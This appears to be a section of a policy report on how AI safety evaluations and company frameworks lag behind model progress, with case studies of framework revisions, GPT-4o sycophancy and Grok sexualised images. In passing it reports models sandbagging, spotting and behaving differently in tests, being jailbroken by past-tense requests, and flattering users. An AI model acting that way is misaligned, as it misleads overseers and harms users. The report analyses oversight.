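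Anthropic also tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test "appears saturated" and used simulated people as targets.

METR has had the same trouble with its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR records how long people take to complete software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this set of tasks was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra reported, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. If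 horizons double every four months, that range spans more than 14 months of progress.

A very hard test can become too easy for AI models in 14 months. The research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, and a test for biological or cyber danger could last for more or less time.

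### Dangers without a test

A developer can keep all its tests difficult and still miss a danger it doesn't test for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that company safety frameworks tend to focus on a few kinds of risk and give less emphasis to others, such as unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

Bengio and colleagues listed the risks covered by twelve frameworks. Eleven included biological or chemical threats, but only three included manipulation and two included discrimination.

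A gap like this is sometimes deliberate. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks from the most advanced AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. A short list lets testers examine each danger more thoroughly, but a harm that isn't on the list can't trigger a safeguard. Persuasion, for example, has been off OpenAI's list since April 2025.

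Some harms are hard to test for because they build up slowly. A user might come to depend on a chatbot for company, or lose a skill by letting the model do the work. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that because such harms accumulate over months of use, a fixed set of prompts run before release can't detect them, even in principle. That may be too strong, since a developer could at least check for warning signs, such as a model discouraging a lonely user from seeing friends. But measuring how much users come to depend on a model would take months.

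Attackers can also create dangers after a model's release. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025.

Developers would find missing categories sooner if they heard about incidents and near misses. However, when the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using information available up to August 2026, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most were also weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions.

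### Thresholds that mark the wrong point

Some rules select models for extra scrutiny based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A regulator can apply this rule before anyone has tested the model, and models with more training compute have generally been more capable.

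Developers now also improve models by letting them do more computation each time they answer, generating intermediate steps before the final answer. This technique is called inference-time scaling. Two models could be trained with the same amount of computation, just under the legal limit, but one might answer immediately while the other works through thousands of steps, checks them and starts again when it finds a mistake. The second would solve problems that the first can't, but the rule would treat them alike because it counts only the computation used in training. A developer could also let a model use more computation per answer months after release, making it more capable without crossing the limit.

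Bengio and colleagues warn that this technique may make compute thresholds less effective. They also report that extra training compute still improves models, so the thresholds still have some value. But a model below the threshold can now be more capable than the people who set it expected. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold, and notes that the boundary also shifts with a model's tools and permissions.

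Thresholds based on what a model can do avoid this problem, but if the developer gives no number, outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed one. In November, Anthropic published results for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the newsletter article *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached the second biological threshold, but asked what number would have, and doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

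Measurements don't always settle whether a model has reached a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates research, including research on AI itself. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below it, partly because the company had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up this work at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. These figures fall on either side of two, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the pace has doubled. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold.

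The results of outside tests can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. It also judged the model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, based partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. These observations date from September 23, but METR published them on November 9, a few days after a fuller assessment that drew on much more internal information.

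Anthropic now puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier system card. This approach suits uncertain evidence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic is still applying the same standard to each new model.

### Tests that don't predict behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world, and give three main reasons for it.

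Many tests don't measure what they are supposed to. On a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may find the right answer through a shortcut without having the skill being tested.

Good test scores also don't guarantee good behaviour with real users. In one study, training language models to sound warm or empathetic raised their error rate by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. Yet the models still scored similarly to more reliable models on standard tests. In another study, models that did well in medical tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

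Testers can't anticipate everything users will try. Researchers found that they could get around some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better in a test than elsewhere. Some models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, which is known as sandbagging and could hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

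Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be increasing. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural tests and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had affected a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It could have made the model more or less cautious, by a little or a lot, so without a better estimate readers can't tell how far to discount the test results.

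*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out three conditions that a safety test has to meet before anyone can draw conclusions about real use:

- The sample must be large enough to reveal differences that matter for safety.
- The test questions must resemble what the model will encounter in use.
- A good result must reflect a general tendency to behave safely, and not just familiarity with that kind of test.

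Sample size matters because serious failures may be rare. A model that gives no harmful answers in 300 tests could still have a true failure rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. At that rate, a million similar requests from users would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

A Google DeepMind safety case shows how hard it is to meet the other conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers checked this argument by building the case against it. They objected that the tests of the model's awareness of its situation were narrow and that the tests of stealth were less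 independent of one another than their number suggested. Google DeepMind had also not shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming on the tests (sandbagging). The reviewers concluded that tests of behaviour alone could not provide enough assurance for a high-stakes release.

According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), scores on safety benchmarks often rise as models become generally more capable, even if developers have done nothing specific to reduce risk. A company could then present general capability gains as progress on safety.

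Developers sometimes keep using tests they no longer trust. Anthropic had raised doubts in several system cards about its test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening. A good score might not mean the DNA would work in a living cell, and the automatic grading could reject valid designs and accept ones that would fail. Anthropic still reported the results for Mythos 5.1, but said it intended to drop the test from future cards.

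### How much can change between two reviews?

The FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark could tell the best models apart for 14 months. If a safety test lasted equally long and the body responsible reviewed it every two years, the test would fail to tell the best models apart for the last 10 months of each review cycle, or about 42% of the time. If a committee chose the test at the start of a three-year drafting process, the test would stop distinguishing the best models 22 months before the standard came out.

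The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If an ability doubles every d months and reviews are T months apart, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews.

The time horizon gives a value for d. METR's original chart showed the length of tasks models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, also gives roughly four months. Progress was slower over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, which Cotra puts at a little less than two doublings a year, or one every six months or slightly longer.

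The table assumes that doubling continues at a constant rate:

| Months between reviews | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if ability doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 64 times |
| 48 | 4,096 times | 256 times |

The last two rows match the review cycle of Australia's television code and the shortest review cycle of the British film board. Both can go several years between reviews because public attitudes change slowly. In the earlier example of ratings creep, film raters who accepted 3% more violence each year took 11 years to accept 38% more. If the length of task an AI model can complete doubles every four months, it grows by 38% in less than two months.

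To limit growth between reviews to a factor of k, the review interval T can be no longer than d × log2(k), where d is the doubling time. At the faster rate, a doubling every four months, standard-setters who can tolerate a fourfold increase have to review their threshold at least every eight months.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though over two years a 10% change could mean growth of anywhere between 44 and 102 times instead of 64. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. Including people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have used stronger people to time the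 harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time but can't be checked without more of METR's data.

The time horizon covers software tasks, and a model could improve at those without becoming better at biology or manipulation, so a model that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The table shows how much one measure of ability could change between reviews, but a threshold for a particular danger would need its own measure.

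Waiting for evidence of harm lengthens the delay. Insurers usually set prices using records of past losses, but Trout and colleagues argue that these records will always lag behind AI because it changes so quickly. A standards body that relied on complaints or accidents would have the same problem, since its evidence would often concern models that developers had already replaced.

### How long do formal standards take?

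The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from the first proposal to publication. National members and technical experts have to agree on the text through several rounds of drafting, comments and votes. Their agreement helps companies in different countries accept the standard, but a test written into the first draft may be obsolete by the final vote.

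ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, avoids this problem by not including such tests. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. These requirements should remain useful for longer than a set of test questions, but they don't specify what score would make a model too dangerous to release.

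European standards have taken longer than planned. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began in October 2025. The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, partly because the standards weren't ready. In the 30 months between the request and this proposal, the length of task that models could complete would have grown 32 times if it doubled every six months, which is close to the trend for that period.

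Those standards mainly concern high-risk uses, not the dangerous abilities of the most advanced models. The EU addresses those abilities in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months and the Commission published in July 2025. A code can be quicker to write because it doesn't have to go through the rounds of national voting that standards do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the formal standards process with "zero drafts". NIST gathers public comments and writes a preliminary text, then offers it to a standards body as a starting point. One of its first topics was the testing and evaluation of AI. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends building on this work to help evaluations keep pace with AI.

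A zero draft can save time only at the start, because the standards body still has to agree on the final text. At a doubling time of four months, models would improve 512-fold during a three-year process. If a zero draft cut the process to two years, they would improve 64-fold. That would greatly reduce the lag, but the standard would still arrive long after the models it was written for.

### Tests that people replaced quickly

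Some evaluators have replaced ageing tests much faster than this. In March 2026, Cotra described METR's time-horizon tasks as nearly saturated. By November 20, METR had released an updated version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The gap was about eight months, long enough for time horizons to double twice at the faster rate.

The new tasks give models more room to fail. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said researchers needed to do much more.

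OpenAI was even quicker to update some of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It had updated them by September 22, within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the original results in the model's system card and added the new ones in an appendix. Publishing both lets readers see whether a score changed because of the test or the model.

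Thresholds aren't always set late. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the most serious levels of danger. When Astra's cyber abilities raised concern in August 2026, the company already had a Critical threshold to compare them with.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a more realistic test, which simulates how people will use a model instead of relying only on unusually difficult or hostile prompts. This method generally predicted behaviour after release better than traditional tests did. The paper still recommends traditional tests for rare but severe dangers, which a simulation of ordinary use might miss.

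Replacing tests will probably become harder as models improve. METR needs to know how long a task takes people, and timing three people on a 100-hour task requires 300 hours of skilled work. Cotra notes that METR has already had to estimate some of the longest times instead of measuring them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

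## What has prompted changes to AI evaluation standards so far?

Complaints and lawsuits have led AI developers to test how chatbots treat ordinary users, but they have had little visible effect on safety frameworks, which cover the most severe dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks a combined twelve times since 2023, mostly citing their own experience of using them. Television's rating criteria have been revised once. In at least half of the twelve AI revisions, the company also removed or relaxed part of its framework.

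### Twelve revisions in under three years

The three companies have published 15 versions between them. The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the Google DeepMind dates come from Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds, with a promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready | New | To prepare for risks that did not exist yet |
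| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; longer gap between full tests | Mixed | Lessons from the first year |
| Anthropic 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Clarity and practicality |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosened | Its analysis of the likely threats |
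| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause alone; adds risk reports | Mixed | Unclear test results, politics and competition |
| Anthropic 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research | Clarified | Readers' comments |
| Anthropic 3.2 | April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews | Tightened | Not stated |
| Anthropic 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of weapon | Unclear | To match the threat better |
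| Anthropic 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see full risk reports; redactions disclosed | Mixed | Issues raised in discussion |
| OpenAI beta | December 2023 | First categories, including persuasion | New | To track and forecast risks |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Persuasion removed; looser release rule | Mixed | Focus on severe harms |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | First thresholds | New | To identify dangerous abilities early |
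| Google DeepMind 2.0 | February 2025 | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals | Added | Experience and expert advice |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation; sharper definitions | Added | Experience and its own research |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds lower warning levels; stronger security | Tightened | To track some risks earlier |

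Anthropic has revised its policy about once every four months on average, although half of its eight revisions came in the few months after the February 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind has averaged about eight months between revisions. OpenAI took 16 months to replace its first version, and the second was almost 20 months old by early December 2026. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach. If the rewrite changes a threshold, it will be the first clear case of a security incident leading one of these companies to change its framework's criteria.

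### What Anthropic learned from using its policy

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which it listed on its web page of changes to the policy. It completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the model might have been more capable than it appeared.

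In version 2.0, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had led teams to focus on running tests often rather than improving them. This is plausible, since a poor test run four times a year may reveal less than a good one run twice. But Anthropic had also missed its own deadline before doubling the time allowed, and no regulator had to approve the change.

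Version 2.0 also ended the use of tests fixed in advance. Anthropic considered it impractical for the board to approve each test beforehand because its most accurate tests changed so often. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This lets testers replace an outdated test without rewriting the policy, but it gives the company more freedom to choose its evidence.

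Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

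In version 2.2, dated May 14, 2025, Anthropic loosened the security standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that standard to a model for the first time. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little risk. The main danger, it said, came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that worked on every request than through an employee stealing the model.

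Google DeepMind, by contrast, raised its recommended security in April 2026 for models that cross its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds. According to Rijo, its change log linked the new level to protection "against non-state actors and insider threats". The two companies had reached different judgements about which attackers mattered, and neither cited a theft or a complaint.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

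The most important loosening came on February 24, 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the more demanding safeguards into the second group and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the accompanying announcement.

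- **Thresholds were hard to read.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, which therefore no longer settled whether a model was safe or dangerous. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
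- **Some safeguards were beyond one company.** The research organisation RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have solved the third problem by defining the higher safeguards so they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Competition connects these reasons. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It changed the rule before the rule could force a damaging decision, which shows that companies can loosen standards in advance as well as tighten them.

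Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one and it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If even one rival has a similar model with poor safeguards, neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay, although it says it would still strongly consider doing so. The earlier promise would have applied whatever the rival did.

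The weakness of this approach is that every developer can refuse to pause until the others do, in which case none will. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to deal with that problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully improving itself, but maintained that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

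Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review it. Anthropic based these reports on a May 2025 report about its safeguards, which it had found useful for understanding and explaining the risks. Separately, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it was already struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, so it promised a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model. It published the one for Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0.

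The largest public complaint came nine months after the rewrite. On November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment, The Next Web reported. It is too early to tell whether the statement will lead to a revision.

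### Three definitions of one threshold

Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated AI research three times in less than five months. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Researchers could get twice as much done without doubling the pace of progress, for example if they still had to wait for computing power.

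Anthropic settled on the pace of progress in version 3.1, 37 days after version 3.0. This is the clearest case of outside comments prompting a change to a framework's criteria, but the change was small. The company wrote on its web page that the edit did not significantly alter the policy's substance, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in its changelog.

In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing each give a threefold gain in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two years at that rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means achieving that gain in one year.

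Version 3.4, effective July 8, dealt with another ambiguity. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools would have doubled the pace of progress but a chip shortage held it at the old rate. Its reason was that the shortage might continue to cancel out the acceleration. The company wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

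Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of July 15, a week after the revised definition took effect, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

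When the figure is 1.97, the wording of a definition can decide the result. Anthropic had given a reason for changing the definition, and this doesn't show that it made the change to get the result it wanted. But if a company can rewrite a threshold a week before judging its models against it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change fixed a problem or just suited the company.

In an amended prospectus for its share sale, filed on November 10, Anthropic changed its judgement and stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The criteria already allowed a decision based on expectations, so only the designation changed, as when one television programme is re-rated. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or publish enough of its forecasts for others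 to check them.

### OpenAI removes persuasion, and European rules bring it back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework assigned a dedicated team to monitor and forecast risks and recommend changes, so in principle the company would not have to wait for a complaint. Persuasion was one of the framework's original risk categories. A model was rated Critical in that category if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

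OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework on April 15, 2025, on the grounds that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that society as a whole has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from testing for it.

OpenAI also relaxed its release rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The last provision makes competition an explicit reason to lower a safeguard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead emphasised stronger requirements for showing that safeguards sufficiently reduce a risk.

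A version of the missing category returned 13 months later in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets European and Californian rules. The framework has risk tiers for the four systemic risks named in the EU's July 2025 code of practice: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

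OpenAI had judged that persuasion did not belong among its severe risks, but a code backed by European law led it to cover manipulation anyway. It did not add persuasion back to the Preparedness Framework, which it still describes as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI now works with its own list of dangers and a second list that largely follows regulators.

### Tests written before there was a harm to complain about

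The first AI safety frameworks are the best examples of standards that companies wrote without waiting for complaints. Anthropic wrote its policy in September 2023, when its models could do little more than chat, to deal with dangers that had not yet appeared. Google DeepMind's first framework covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research, according to a summary in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

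Testing for biological misuse began earlier. OpenAI had chemists and other specialists probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. That July, Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information from its model. Nobody had yet used a chatbot to carry out a biological attack, so the developers were relying on experts' predictions of what could go wrong rather than on complaints from victims.

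In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer rule out that they were needed. It did not wait for an attack or for a clear test result showing that a threshold had been crossed.

Google DeepMind's addition of a harmful manipulation threshold in September 2025 looks like another early move. The threshold covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said the threshold built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. It cited no lawsuit or scandal when it published the threshold, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company emphasised applying safeguards before systems became dangerous.

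But others had raised the danger first. OpenAI had listed persuasion 21 months earlier, and the EU had published its code, which names manipulation as one of four risks, only two months before. Google signed that code. The change came before any major case of the severe harm it describes, but EU law may have influenced its timing, or even the decision to make it, despite the company's own explanation.

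A clearer example is the April 2026 revision, in which Google DeepMind added two Tracked Capability Levels below its main thresholds to capture significant but less severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the revision, explains that reaching either level triggers a proportionate assessment and response before the risk becomes severe. The company used the weapons level within six months, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a separate assessment of it.

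### The flattering GPT-4o update

The case closest to television began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Ten days earlier, the company had dropped persuasion from its framework. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

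In a post on May 2, OpenAI traced the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal rewarded flattery and weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests had not caught the model's sycophancy. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against encouraging numbers. It relied on the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

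OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to that process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. It had previously reserved formal blocks mainly for other safety risks. It planned to let some users try updates early and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

OpenAI kept its main promise just over three months after making it, when it released GPT-5 on August 7 and included sycophancy results in the system card. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, on a scale where lower was better.

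In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed that five AI assistants consistently gave sycophantic answers, and that human ratings could encourage this. OpenAI had also discussed the risk internally, but it did not promise to test for sycophancy before release until 18 months after the paper, following a week of public ridicule.

Television's first revision was similar. Parents' groups had explained the weakness of age-only ratings before a clip of a violent police drama made it hard to ignore. In both cases, the people in charge had heard the argument but changed the standard only after a vivid example. However, OpenAI changed its standard much faster once the example appeared, and without a threat of legislation.

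Keeping persuasion in the Preparedness Framework would probably not have prevented the episode. The old threshold concerned a model that could change almost anyone's mind, and a test for that could easily miss GPT-4o's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear.

### Tests for emotional reliance and mental health

The cause of OpenAI's next addition is harder to identify. On October 27, 2025, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for new models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. Emotional reliance means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot that displaces a person's relationships or daily life.

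The lawsuits and the company's own work overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o warns that users might become emotionally reliant on it |
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish research linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness and dependence |
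| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency |
| August 26, 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI announces the new baseline tests |
| November 6, 2025 | Seven more lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of contributing to suicides and delusions |

OpenAI announced the tests 62 days after the Raine lawsuit and ten days before the seven others, so the later suits can't have caused the change. The Raine case could have sped it up, but OpenAI had been studying the problem for at least a year and had admitted a failure three weeks before the parents sued. The company itself credited work with more than 170 mental health experts.

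OpenAI warned about emotional reliance in August 2024 but took almost 15 months to make it a standard test. In its explanation of the sycophantic update it had withdrawn, the company said its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The test became a requirement only after that withdrawal, a death and a lawsuit.

OpenAI's measurements also show that lawsuits are a poor guide to the size of a problem. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that would be roughly 1.2 million people a week, compared with eight lawsuits against the company by early November. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their distress, but a developer looking only at legal complaints would have missed almost everyone whose conversations it needed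 to examine.

Testing for these problems has since become routine elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 on mental health, as part of its standard evaluations. But these tests are not part of the main safety frameworks. OpenAI did not create a tracked category for emotional reliance or publish a score that would require it to stop a release, so outsiders know that it runs a test but not what result would count as a failure.

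### Sexualised images made with Grok

A scandal over sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led to quick restrictions but a weaker response on testing. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. It often produced images of women, and sometimes of children, in transparent clothing or tiny bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

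On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this turned an abusive feature into a paid one. On January 14, after Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

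These measures changed what the product would do. The company did not announce a new evaluation, a maximum failure rate or a rule for when it would withhold a future image model. A filter can stop a known kind of request, but without a test before release, the company may not discover that a new model can produce the same images another way.

Before the scandal, in May 2025, 404 Media had reported that Grok would respond to requests to remove women's clothes in photographs posted on X. X introduced its broader restriction about eight months later, when the images had become far more numerous and governments were threatening action. The American film board had likewise faced disputes over similar films before it introduced PG-13.

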